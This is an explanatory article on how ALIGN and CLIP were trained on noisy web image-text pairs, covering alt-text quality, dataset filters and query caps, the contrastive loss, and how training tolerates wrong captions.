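# Training on noisy web image-text pairs: ALIGN, CLIP, and the effects on robustness and provenance

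## Alt text and the shift away from hand-labelled images

Image-recognition systems long learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed list of categories. Since 2021 many have learned instead from web image-text pairs, which are pictures that software collects from web pages along with whatever words the pages attach to them. These pairs are plentiful and easy to collect, but nobody checks that the words fit the picture. Two systems brought the method to prominence. Jia, Yang and colleagues trained Google's ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs (*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, 2021), and Radford, Kim and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Both systems could then name the objects in a photograph, or find the photograph that matched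 a sentence, without hand-labelled examples of the task.

### What alt text is for

All of ALIGN's text was alt text, the words that a web page attaches to an image in its code. CLIP's text came from a mix of public web sources. Browsers display alt text when an image fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud to blind people in place of the image. Search engines also use it, according to W3C, a consortium that develops web standards, and some site owners write it mainly for search engines. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of scraped training data, points to ranking schemes that rely on large amounts of poor alt text.

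Alt text that follows the rules may still be useless as a caption. WHATWG (2026), the group that maintains the HTML standard, asks for text that could replace the image without changing the meaning of the page, rather than text that describes the image. In one example, a page places the reader in a field west of a house and then shows a photograph. WHATWG approves the alt text "The house is white, with a boarded front door." but rejects "A white house, with a boarded front door", which most people would call a good caption. An icon that marks film news gets "Movies", a company's logo gets the company's name, never the word "logo", and a diagram that repeats the paragraph above it gets an empty string.

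Many web authors are much less careful than that. WebAIM (2021), an accessibility organisation that scans a million popular home pages every year, found that 26% of images had no alt text in the year ALIGN was published. Of the alt texts that existed, 9.6% were questionable or repetitive, such as the word "image", a file name, or a copy of the text next to the picture. WebAIM (2025) reported 18.5% and 13.4% for the same two measures, and Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives the second as 10.8% in the 2026 scan. More images now have alt text, but its quality shows no clear trend. The scans also undercount bad alt text, because they can detect a file name but not a fluent sentence about the wrong thing.

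Alt text is often missing or very short on sites in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Bhuiyan, Zaki and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Visitors are Bilingual*, crawled 120,000 popular sites in 12 languages. On the average site, 17% of images had no alt text and another 25% had empty alt text, and the typical text was two words long. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), a small group of people who depend on alt text guessed that 30% of the images they meet online have any, and that at most a fifth of those texts describe the image adequately. Their 30% is far below WebAIM's count, probably because people listening to a page don't count empty or meaningless alt text.

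### What the noise looks like

A *weakly aligned pair* is an image and a text that occur together on the web, with no check that the text describes the image. Jia and colleagues print six pairs drawn at random from ALIGN's training set. The texts include "motorcycle front wheel", "moustache seamless wallpaper design", "file london barge race 2 jpg" and one that begins "thumbnail for version as of". The first would pass as a caption, but the last would fit any image file on the site.

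Researchers call the mismatch "noise", which lumps together several quite different faults:

| Kind of noise | Example | What the text offers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text | "cristina", on more than ten images | A name with no reliable link to any one picture |
| Generic text | "image", "graphic", "1920x1080" | Nothing that separates this picture from millions of others |
| File name | "file london barge race 2 jpg" | Often the real subject, between scraps such as "file" and "jpg" |
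| Partial description | "st oswalds way and shops" | A place name, which pixels alone rarely reveal, and one visible thing |
| Text about the page | "thumbnail for version as of…", "Help" on an icon | The workings of the website |

Some of these faults should do more harm than others. A generic text wastes a training example, while a wrong one pushes the model towards a false association. A file name may do hardly any damage, since it can still contain useful words such as "london", "barge" and "race". Jia and colleagues apparently take a similar view, because they mark only one of their six samples as clearly noisy although two are file names. Six pairs are too few to estimate a noise rate, and Jia and Yang (2021), in *ALIGN*, the blog post that announced the system, warn only that some texts are partly or wholly unrelated to their images.

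### Hand labels and cleaned captions

Before web image-text pairs, the dominant training set was ImageNet. Crowd workers sorted its 1.28 million training images into 1,000 classes. A network trained on it can predict only those classes, and to add a class, someone has to gather and label more images.

Larger collections took less labour per image but still used a fixed list of labels. JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, has noisy labels from 18,291 classes. In 2018 Mahajan and colleagues used hashtags as labels for 3.5 billion Instagram photos, but they chose hashtags related to ImageNet's classes. Radford and colleagues regard both efforts as a compromise, since designing the labels in advance limits what a model can learn from them.

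Sentences have no such limit, and researchers had been trying to train image models on them for over 20 years, but they had too few suitable examples. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which use descriptions written by people for the purpose, have about 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M has 100 million photos, but Radford and colleagues found that only 15 million had titles or descriptions in natural English. Many of the titles were camera file names like 20160716_113957.JPG. Jia and colleagues put the datasets then used to train joint image-and-text models at around 10 million examples.

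Conceptual Captions is the most instructive of these sets, because Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, began with alt text, just as ALIGN would, and then scrubbed it. They started from about a billion English web pages with over 5 billion candidate images. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* gives the steps:

1. Filters for size, shape and adult content threw out more than 65% of the candidates.
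2. Text filters removed hashtags, search-engine bait, strongly emotional wording and the like. Only 3% of the candidates got through.
3. An image classifier assigned labels to each picture, and software dropped the pair if no word of the text matched any label. This cost about 60% of what was left.
4. Software replaced names with general concepts, so that "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert" and a named former Miss World became "actor". About 20% of the samples fell out here, often because too little of the sentence survived.
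5. A last pass kept only concepts with more than 100 mentions, some 16,000 of them.

The filtering rejected 99.94% of candidates and left a training set of 3,318,333 pairs. If each step's rate applies to the pairs left by the previous step, the first four steps would leave roughly 17 million pairs. The final step, along with any that Google does not list, would then have removed about four in five of those.

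In *Conceptual Captions*, the blog post that introduced the dataset of the same name, Sharma and Soricut (2018) compared captioning models trained on it with models trained on MS-COCO's human-written captions. Human raters scored the models' captions for photos from neither dataset. The models trained on Conceptual Captions did better with both of the network designs that Google tried.

Cleaning removed content as well as errors. It deleted "Los Angeles" and shortened "Italian cuisine" to "cuisine". The last pass dropped concepts that were too rare, including "baguette", "bridle" and "funnel", which are all ordinary visible objects. The third step also made the dataset depend on labels again, because it kept a pair only if an existing classifier's labels already included a word for something in the picture.

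### Two encoders and the tests for them

ALIGN and CLIP both use a *dual encoder*, a pair of networks that map images and text into the same vector space. Each network turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and the similarity between an image and a text is how closely their vectors point in the same direction. Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which raises this similarity for an image and its own text and lowers it for the image and the other texts in the same batch.

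The design is fast because the two networks process images and texts separately. A search service can compute the vectors of its picture library once, store them, and compare each new query against them; Jia and colleagues did this with 160 million images. The main competing models in 2021 used cross-attention, in which one network processes an image and a text together and so has to run again for every candidate pair. Jia and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude slower and impractical for real search.

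The dual encoder also makes *zero-shot classification* possible, which is labelling images without training on that task. The text encoder converts each class name to a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the software picks the class whose vector is nearest the image's. The wording of the class names affects accuracy, partly because a bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a…" before each class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates. A zero-shot model may still have seen the same kinds of object in training. CLIP's training pairs surely included many dogs, only without ImageNet's labels.

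ImageNet thus took on a second role as a benchmark. Before CLIP, the best zero-shot system of this general kind had reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on all 1.28 million labels, and ALIGN reached 76.4%. The best classifier with access to ImageNet's labels had reached 88.4% when CLIP came out. Radford and colleagues warn against crediting the whole improvement to their method, since CLIP had ten times the data of the older system and needed nearly 100 times the computation per prediction. ImageNet also tests only whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and the same CLIP model was weak at counting objects, reading traffic signs and classifying satellite images.

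*Retrieval* tests how well a model matches pictures with whole sentences. Given a caption, the model ranks every photograph in a test set, or given a photograph, it ranks every caption. *Recall at 1*, or R@1, is the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is a correct match. Without further training, ALIGN's text-to-image R@1 was 75.7% on Flickr30K, which has 1,000 test photographs, and 45.6% on MS-COCO. The MS-COCO figure is lower partly because its test set has 5,000 photographs, so R@1 figures are comparable only within one benchmark.

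*Nearest-neighbour accuracy* tests the image encoder without using text. For each ImageNet test photograph, software uses the encoder to find the most similar image in ImageNet's labelled training set, then checks whether the two belong to the same class. The labels are used only for this check, not for training. Jia and colleagues used this measure alongside retrieval to compare versions of ALIGN, because it shows whether the image encoder has improved regardless of how well the text encoder handles class names.

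### ALIGN's question, and who uses the encoders now

Sharma and Soricut noted in 2018 that looser settings would give ten times as many pairs at lower precision. Jia and colleagues followed the Conceptual Captions procedure for collecting alt text but replaced most of the cleaning with simple filters, which gave them more than 500 times as many pairs. They concluded that the scale of their corpus "can make up for its noise".

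That answer could mean that a huge raw set beats a small clean one, which is what a laboratory needs to know if cleaning is the bottleneck. It could also mean, more strongly, that cleaning stops mattering once the set is large. ALIGN's experiments test only the weaker claim, because none of them compares a large raw set with a large cleaned one.

How ALIGN and CLIP were trained still matters because image encoders of this type became parts of other systems. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture in prose, usually joins an image encoder to a large language model, and Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this as the standard architecture. Training such a system from scratch is expensive, so builders often take both parts ready-made and train a small network to connect them. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how LLaVA attaches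 CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna, and notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 also uses CLIP's vectors. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent models have converged on the LLaVA pattern of a pretrained image encoder feeding a pretrained language model.

*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as successors to CLIP. SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately instead of against the whole batch, and SigLIP 2 adds training objectives to sharpen the detail in the image vectors. *Where To Look?* (August 2026) reports that recent multimodal models widely use SigLIP-based encoders. Researchers still find new uses for CLIP-style encoders. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses them to model where people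 look in a scene while listening to speech.

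## How the ALIGN and CLIP datasets were assembled

Google and OpenAI both used software to choose their image-text pairs. For ALIGN, Google's team started with a very large collection of images with English alt text and removed the worst pairs. For CLIP, OpenAI's team searched for pairs whose text included words or names from a list.

### ALIGN's filters

Jia and colleagues, who dropped most of the Conceptual Captions cleaning to "trade quality for scale", had five rules for images:

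1. Remove pornographic images.
2. Keep an image only if its shorter side is longer than 200 pixels. This excludes most icons and thumbnails.
3. Keep it only if its aspect ratio is below 3, which excludes long banners.
4. Discard any image that has more than 1,000 alt texts. Such an image is probably a placeholder or a stock graphic that many sites reuse.
5. Remove copies and near-copies of the test images in all the benchmarks, including ImageNet, Flickr30K and MS-COCO.

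Removing copies of test images was the most elaborate step. Comparing just the 5,000 MS-COCO test photographs with 1.8 billion web images would take nine trillion comparisons. To reduce that number, the team trained a separate image model on a large labelled dataset, used its vectors to define about 4,000 clusters, and found the ten clusters nearest to each image. They compared a web image with a test image only if the two shared at least three of those clusters. If the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.975, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way, the web image counted as a near-copy. The team set that threshold using human ratings and artificially altered images. Preparing ALIGN's data therefore did involve labels and human judgement, but only to keep test images out of the training data.

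There were three rules for text:

1. Drop any alt text that appears on more than 10 images, such as "1920x1080", "alt_img" or "cristina".
2. Drop any alt text with a rare token, meaning one outside the 100 million most frequent unigrams (single words) and bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) in the raw data. This removes debris such as strings of web-address parameters.
3. Drop any alt text with fewer than 3 words or more than 20.

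These rules left 1.8 billion English pairs. The number of distinct images may be smaller, because an image with 900 alt texts passes the image rules and could appear in hundreds of pairs.

The invented examples below show what the text rules do. In each case the picture itself passes the image rules.

| Alt text | Picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | A dog | Fails: fewer than 3 words |
| "view of our hotel" | 40 different photos of a hotel's rooms, pool and car park | Fails: on more than 10 images |
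| "img 7fq2kx9w thumb" | A kitchen | Fails: rare token |
| A careful 27-word description of a painting, for blind visitors | The painting | Fails: more than 20 words |
| "red bicycle against a brick wall" | A red bicycle against a brick wall | Passes |
| "red bicycle against a brick wall" | A sleeping cat | Passes |

A caption about a bicycle can pass ALIGN's filters even when the picture shows a cat, because none of the filters compares the text with the image. Conceptual Captions had used a classifier to make this comparison, but ALIGN dropped that step. Later dataset builders restored the comparison by scoring each pair with an existing CLIP model.

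The ten-image rule is also crude, because it deletes every copy of a common text instead of keeping ten. "Eiffel Tower at night" surely appears on more than ten images, so all the pairs with exactly that text would go, while "Eiffel Tower at night with Anna" would probably stay. A useless text can pass if it varies a little from image to image. The ALIGN sample that begins "thumbnail for version as of" apparently goes on to give a date. Thousands of images may have a text like this, but few would have exactly the same one because the dates differ.

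Jia and colleagues do not say whether the rare-token rule checks only single words or also pairs of adjacent words. If it checks only single words, a list of 100 million entries has room for almost any name or common misspelling, so the rule removes little except junk. If every pair of adjacent words must also be on the list, the rule could discard an accurate caption because it describes something unusual, such as a "tartan submarine".

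### CLIP's queries

OpenAI collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs from "a variety of publicly available sources", according to the CLIP paper. According to CLIP's model card, OpenAI crawled "a handful of websites" and added existing datasets such as YFCC100M. It crawled only sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, whereas Google removed pornographic images individually from ALIGN's dataset.

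OpenAI selected pairs from this material if their text contained at least one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most about 20,000 pairs per query. The search used only the text, whereas most earlier work of this kind used ordinary image search engines, which already rank pictures by relevance.

The query list has four parts. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt it at Meta and arrived at these sizes:

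- 251,465 single words, which are all those that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.
- 100,646 word pairs with high *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For words x and y it is log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], where p is the probability of each word or of the pair. "San Francisco" scores high, because "Francisco" rarely appears without "San", and "of the" scores low.
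- 61,235 titles of popular Wikipedia articles.
- 86,654 entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

Only the rules for single words and for WordNet are fully public. OpenAI didn't publish its cut-offs for word pairs and article titles, so Xu and colleagues allotted about 100,000 places to word pairs and filled the rest with titles. They ranked the titles by page views because they couldn't find the search volumes OpenAI used. OpenAI's list may therefore have a rather different mix of pairs and titles.

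ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, so CLIP's queries cover the categories in its best-known test. This may have helped CLIP on ImageNet, although ALIGN scored 0.2 points higher without a query list.

CLIP's search treats some of the invented alt texts differently from ALIGN's rules. "Dog" matches a query even though it is a single word, and Xu and colleagues use the same word to argue against filters that remove short texts. The wrong bicycle caption would still match, because neither the search nor ALIGN's rules compare the text with the picture.

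### What the cap does to common words

Texts match a query easily because the query list includes words like "of", "the" and "photo". In Meta's reconstruction, about half of English texts matched at least one query. Most of the balancing comes from the cap of 20,000 pairs per query.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on their own candidate pool, which held 1.6 billion pairs with at least one match each. A text can match several queries, and the average was 3.5, which gave 5.6 billion matches in total. These were very unevenly spread:

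- About 16,000 queries, 3.2% of the list, had more than 20,000 matches each. Together they accounted for about 95% of all matches.
- "Of" had 120 million matches and "photo" had 54 million.
- Some 114,000 queries, nearly a quarter of the list, had no matches at all.

Capping each of the 16,000 common queries at 20,000 matches would reduce their total from 5.35 billion to 320 million. The rarer queries would keep their roughly 250 million matches, so their share of the total would rise from about 5% to over 40%. The cap only removes matches for common queries, so it can't supply images for the 114,000 queries that had none.

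A common word doesn't doom a text, because the text may also match something rarer. In Meta's version of the procedure, the software makes a separate random draw for each query that a text matches, and one success is enough to keep the pair. If query *i* has nᵢ matches in the pool, the chance that a pair survives is

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − min(1, 20,000 / nᵢ)).

A text whose only match is "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. A text that matches three queries with 40,000 matches each has a 7 in 8 chance, because each query gives it an even chance. "Photo of a xylophone" is certain to be kept if "xylophone" has fewer than 20,000 matches. The procedure therefore favours specific or long texts over texts like "untitled photo".

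Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain after the cap. Their procedure implies a larger number, because the cap limits how many pairs each query contributes, and many texts containing "photo" must get in through other queries.

These figures describe Meta's pool, which came from a public archive of web pages gathered between January 2021 and January 2023. CLIP's pool was older and came from different sources. OpenAI didn't explain how it chose 20,000 pairs when a query matched more than that, so Meta's random sampling is its interpretation of the method.

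Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Balance*, treat the cap as an instance of a general statistical technique called balancing. In a table with a row for every text and a column for every keyword, balancing rescales the columns until their totals match a chosen target. Here the totals move towards being equal, so "the" loses most of its texts and "xylophone" loses none. Liu and colleagues prove that balancing makes estimates from a limited sample less variable, but their proof assumes that the target proportions are the true ones. Keywords are not equally common on the web, so the proof doesn't show whether making their counts more equal in a web crawl is a good idea.

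### Natural and flattened frequencies

Jia and colleagues regard the training data as the key difference between ALIGN and CLIP. They say ALIGN keeps the "natural distribution" of image-text pairs on the web. If the web has a thousand times as many pictures of weddings as of looms, ALIGN's training set has roughly the same ratio. CLIP's cap pushes the numbers of wedding and loom pictures closer to equal.

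ALIGN's distribution isn't entirely natural, since the ten-image rule removes the most repeated texts and the length rule removes one-word captions. In one respect ALIGN is stricter than CLIP, because it removes a text that is too common entirely, while CLIP keeps 20,000 pairs for an over-common query. But ALIGN's rule applies to whole texts, so it doesn't limit how often a word or subject appears as long as the wording varies.

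The ALIGN paper's abstract also describes CLIP's method as curation. It lists CLIP with Conceptual Captions and MS-COCO as datasets that need a "non-trivial" collection and cleaning process, and says this "costly curation process" limits the size of datasets. The grouping is odd because people wrote MS-COCO's captions, while CLIP's pairs came from an automatic text search. OpenAI describes its own data-gathering as "mostly non-interventionist", which is close to what Google claims for ALIGN.

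"Curation" is fair if it means choosing the mixture of subjects, but misleading if it suggests that someone checked the captions. Jia and colleagues also call the query list an "allowlist of high-frequency visual concepts", but it includes non-visual words such as "of" and "the". Their point about size is stronger, because flattening does discard a lot of data. In Meta's reconstruction, the cap shrank a pool of 1.6 billion matching pairs to 400 million.

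### The multilingual version of ALIGN

CLIP's query list is in English, and OpenAI advises against using the model in other languages. ALIGN has no such list, and Jia and colleagues say that none of their filters depends on the language. To build a multilingual dataset, they dropped the English-only restriction and gathered 1.8 billion pairs in more than 100 languages, the same number as in the English set. They also built a new vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces, the fragments the text encoder splits its input into, because the English model's 100,000 would not cover the other languages. They changed nothing else in training.

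They tested the model on Multi30k, which extends Flickr30K's captions to German, French and Czech. The scores below are mean recall, the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10 for image-to-text and text-to-image search. M³P and UC² are earlier multilingual models. Fine-tuning means further training on Multi30k.

| Model | English | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M³P, no fine-tuning | 57.9 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 20.4 |
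| English ALIGN, no fine-tuning | 92.2 | – | – | – |
| Multilingual ALIGN, no fine-tuning | 90.2 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 63.2 |
| M³P, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| UC², fine-tuned | 88.2 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 81.2 |

Without fine-tuning, multilingual ALIGN beat M³P by a wide margin in every language. It roughly matched the fine-tuned models in English, German and French, but fell well behind them in Czech. It scored two points lower in English than the English-only model, a small drop given that its training set was the same size but also covered more than 100 other languages.

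The test covers only four European languages, all in the Latin alphabet, and the claim that the filters don't depend on language is doubtful outside that group. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a limit of 3 to 20 words requires a way to split the text, which Jia and colleagues don't describe. They also don't say whether they made a separate list of frequent tokens for each language. With a single list, an ordinary word in a small language would be more likely to count as rare. The three-word minimum could also discard many pairs, since Bhuiyan and colleagues typically found two-word alt texts.

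### What neither laboratory disclosed

The filter rules and the query method are public, but much of the information needed to trace or repeat the collection is not:

- **Source sites.** Jia and colleagues name none. OpenAI names YFCC100M but not the websites that it crawled.
- **Dates.** Neither paper says when the collection took place. CLIP's data must be older than the model, which dates from January 2021.
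- **Licences.** Neither paper reports the terms on which the training images were available. Jia and colleagues do mention a licence for the 160 million images in their search demonstration, which all carried a Creative Commons licence, but they kept those images separate from the training set.
- **Rejection rates.** Google published them for Conceptual Captions, but not for ALIGN. Jia and colleagues give neither the size of the raw collection nor the number of pairs that each rule removed. OpenAI doesn't give the size of CLIP's candidate pool, or say how many queries reached the cap and how many found nothing.

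OpenAI also said that it would not release CLIP's dataset, and ALIGN's is still private. Jia and colleagues recommend further analysis of harmful alt text, stereotypes and the mix of people in the data before anyone uses a model like ALIGN in production, but only Google can examine the pairs. OpenAI says that CLIP's data leans towards developed countries and towards younger, male internet users, but it infers this from who is most connected to the internet and gives no count from the dataset.

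## How contrastive training copes with wrong captions

None of ALIGN's filters compare a caption with its picture, so an unknown share of its 1.8 billion pairs have the wrong text. The contrastive loss treats every pair, including these, as a correct match. Training still works as long as most of the errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out.

### ALIGN's loss

At each training step the software draws a batch of N pairs, and the two encoders turn every image and text in it into a vector. Jia and colleagues then add two losses together:

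L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / σ) ]

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(yᵢ·xᵢ / σ) / Σⱼ exp(yᵢ·xⱼ / σ) ]

- xᵢ is the vector of the image in pair i, and yⱼ is the vector of the text in pair j. Both have length 1.
- xᵢ·yⱼ is the similarity of the two, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- N is the batch size, and i and j run from 1 to N.
- σ is the *temperature*, the number that divides the similarities.

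The fraction in square brackets is a *softmax*, which turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The first loss is low when each image's own text gets a high probability among all N texts, and the second is low when each text's own image gets a high probability among all N images. Jia and colleagues compare this to ordinary image classification, with the difference that the text encoder generates the labels.

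ALIGN trained on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips, with 16 image-text pairs on each. Each core held only 15 texts from other pairs, or *negatives*, to compare with a given image. Jia and colleagues therefore pooled the vectors from all the cores into one batch of 16,384 pairs, which gave each image 16,383 negatives.

A batch of 16,384 pairs needs a low temperature σ, because similarities run only from −1 to 1, too narrow a range for the softmax to single out the match. At σ = 1, a matching pair with similarity 1 would get a probability of only 0.00045, even if the other 16,383 candidates all had similarity −1. Dividing the similarities by a small σ widens the differences. ALIGN learned σ along with its other parameters, starting from 1.0. Within 100,000 steps σ usually fell to about 1.2 times its final value, which was about 1/64 in the version that Jia and colleagues used for their comparisons.

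Jia and colleagues also set *label smoothing* to 0.1. In its usual form, this lowers the target probability for the paired text from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the whole batch. The model then can't reduce its loss by becoming completely certain of a pair, which should slightly limit the harm from wrong captions, though they don't report testing this.

The full ALIGN model used EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network, for images and BERT-Large, a transformer, for text. Both started from random weights. Training took 1.2 million steps, which is roughly 12 passes through the data, or about 20 billion pairs counting repeats.

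### A batch of three

In an example batch of three pairs, with temperature σ = 1/64, one image is a photo of a red bicycle. Its similarity is 0.30 with its own caption, and 0.25 and 0.20 with the other two. Dividing by σ gives 19.2, 16.0 and 12.8, and the softmax gives the bicycle's caption a probability of 0.96. The loss for this image is −log 0.96, or 0.04.

If the web page's caption is wrong and its similarity to the image is only 0.20, while the other two texts stay at 0.25 and 0.20, the caption gets a probability of 0.04 and the loss is 3.3.

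The loss pulls an image towards its paired text with a strength proportional to 1 minus that text's probability, so the pull towards the wrong caption is about 24 times as strong as the pull towards the right one was. The loss also pushes the image away from the text at 0.25, which has nothing to do with the error. That text now has a probability of 0.92, so the push is almost as strong as the pull towards the wrong caption.

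The imbalance depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Loss with right caption | Loss with wrong caption | Pull of wrong caption relative to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.03 times |
| 1/32 | 0.22 | 1.94 | 4.4 times |
| 1/64 | 0.04 | 3.28 | 24 times |
| 1/128 | 0.002 | 6.40 | 600 times |

In real training the similarities would shift as the temperature changed, so the table shows only the general tendency. A loss with a low temperature concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong, including those with wrong captions.

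Contrastive training tolerates randomly wrong captions because they pull image embeddings in no common direction. One mislabelled cat photo pulls the embeddings of cat photos towards "red bicycle against a brick wall", another towards text about a hotel lobby, and a third towards text about a tax form. Correct captions all pull them towards text about cats, and over millions of pairs that shared pull adds up while the random pulls mostly cancel out.

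### How much random errors cost

A toy calculation puts a rough price on random errors. Suppose that each correct pair nudges the model towards the right association by m on average, with random scatter of variance v. Mismatched pairs have the same scatter, but their average nudge is zero. If a share p of n pairs is mismatched, the average nudge is (1 − p)m and its variance is about v/n. The ratio of signal to scatter is then

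(1 − p) m √n / √v.

A clean set of n′ pairs has a ratio of m √n′ / √v. This equals the noisy set's ratio when n′ = n(1 − p)², so n noisy pairs are equivalent to about n(1 − p)² clean ones. The calculation is only illustrative, but Jia and colleagues did measure how many real noisy pairs it takes to match a set of cleaned ones.

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) proves a version of the same rule. In its model, each image and text comes from a hidden concept plus noise. A share η of the pairs (1 − p in the notation above) have the same concept on both sides, and the rest have two unrelated concepts. The encoders and the loss are linear, so training amounts to measuring how image features vary together with text features. Mismatched pairs contribute nothing to this measurement on average, so the measured relationship shrinks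 to η times its size in clean data, while the sampling error still falls as 1/√n. The model's error is therefore proportional to 1/(η√n), the same as with η²n clean pairs.

A perfect filter would do better, because removing the wrong pairs leaves ηn clean ones. For a dataset of ALIGN's size the two formulas give:

| Share of mismatched pairs | Worth in clean pairs if all are kept | Worth after perfect filtering |
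|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.69 billion | 1.75 billion |
| 20% | 1.15 billion | 1.44 billion |
| 50% | 0.45 billion | 0.90 billion |

Nobody has published the share of wrong captions in ALIGN's training data. *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) puts the share at about 3% to 20% for CC120K, a set of about 120,000 pairs from the internet. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026), a study of sound and video, shuffled 15% of its pairs to imitate the noise expected in internet data. ALIGN's share could be higher than either figure because its captions had so little cleaning.

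Even for random errors, the rule is probably too optimistic late in training. It assumes that wrong pairs scatter the model's updates no more than right ones do, but in the batch of three the wrong caption pulled 24 times as hard, which would add a lot of scatter. The assumption is more reasonable early on, when the model can't yet tell right captions from wrong ones.

### Noise that repeats

Wrong captions don't cancel out when they are wrong in the same way. If a million images have the same watermark and the same useless text, their effects on training add up just as those of correct captions do.

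*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) gives examples from a web dataset of captions that received conflicting scores from two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP. A variant of the CLIP score gave an image captioned "Steam user avatar image" 0.274, while BLIP gave the pair a match score of 0.001. The scores for "WIRED- screenshot thumbnail" and "NAMESET" conflicted in a similar way. CLIP may have seen so much of this text that it learned what such images look like. The Steam caption may even be accurate, but it describes the image's role on the website, not what the picture shows.

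A better reason for ALIGN's rule against texts that appear on more than ten images is that it removes exact repeats, which the loss can't average away. The rule can't find random mismatches, but the loss tolerates those fairly well. Boilerplate that changes slightly from page to page still gets through, as do deliberately planted pairs.

### False negatives

The loss can also cause errors when every caption is correct. It treats each text as matching only one image in the batch, so if two photos both show a white mug, it pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even though that caption fits. A matching image and caption pushed apart this way are called a *false negative*. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) lists false negatives alongside mismatched pairs as the two main faults of training on web data, and warns that false negatives matter most in large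 batches.

If a caption also fits one in every 10,000 other images, a batch of 2,048 would contain 0.2 other suitable images on average, and a batch of 16,384 would contain 1.6. When two texts fit an image equally well, the model can do no better than give each half the probability, so the loss for that image can't fall below 0.69.

Jia and colleagues reduced the batch from 16,384 to 2,048 when they fine-tuned ALIGN on Flickr30K and MS-COCO, because the original batch was large relative to these datasets. Flickr30K has about 30,000 training photos, and the original batch would have been more than half that number.

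Short captions make the problem worse because each one covers only part of its picture. *AspectCLIP* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two photos of aeroplanes, one with a caption about an airliner's new livery and the other captioned "digital art selected for the #". The airliner caption also describes something visible in the second photo, yet the loss pushes that caption and photo apart.

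### What ALIGN's ablations show

If false negatives were doing serious damage during ALIGN's main training, using fewer negatives should have helped. Jia and colleagues tested this with *ablations*, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. Their baseline was a smaller ALIGN with EfficientNet-B5 and BERT-Base, vectors of 640 numbers and a learned temperature. The scores below are R@1 on MS-COCO and nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

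| Version | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.7 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
| Half of the negatives | 50.2 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| A quarter of the negatives | 48.7 | 35.8 | 63.3 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/128 | 52.2 | 36.5 | 64.8 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/64 | 52.2 | 37.3 | 64.8 |
| Temperature fixed at 1/32 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 |
| Vectors of 320 numbers | 50.3 | 34.1 | 64.0 |
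| Vectors of 160 numbers | 47.0 | 34.4 | 63.7 |
| Vectors of 80 numbers | 42.0 | 29.3 | 61.9 |

Using fewer negatives made every score modestly worse. On diverse web data and at this batch size, extra negatives apparently help more than the false ones among them hurt.

Doubling the temperature σ from 1/64 to 1/32 lowered scores by more than 10 points on both retrieval tests, while halving it to 1/128 changed little. A lower temperature sharpens the loss and puts more weight on wrong captions, so these results are mild evidence that wrong captions were not the main obstacle. Jia and colleagues kept the learned temperature because it performed about as well as the best fixed values and made training easier.

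Longer vectors improved results, except for a tiny drop in text-to-image search, and the full ALIGN model uses vectors of 1,376 numbers. None of these experiments changed the share of wrong captions, so they test ALIGN's tolerance for noise only indirectly.

### Memorisation

Errors from wrong captions average out only if the model can't memorise each wrong pair. A large model that sees a small dataset many times can memorise, for example, that a particular photo of a cat goes with a caption about a bicycle.

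Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, scored memorization by comparing CLIP models trained on a given pair with models that had not seen it. A higher score means that a model's match between image and text depends more on having seen that exact pair. They trained on MS-COCO for 100 passes and shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs being tested. The shuffled pairs scored 0.586 and the correct ones 0.440. Without shuffling, the correct pairs scored 0.438, so the wrong captions hardly affected how strongly the model memorized the correct pairs.

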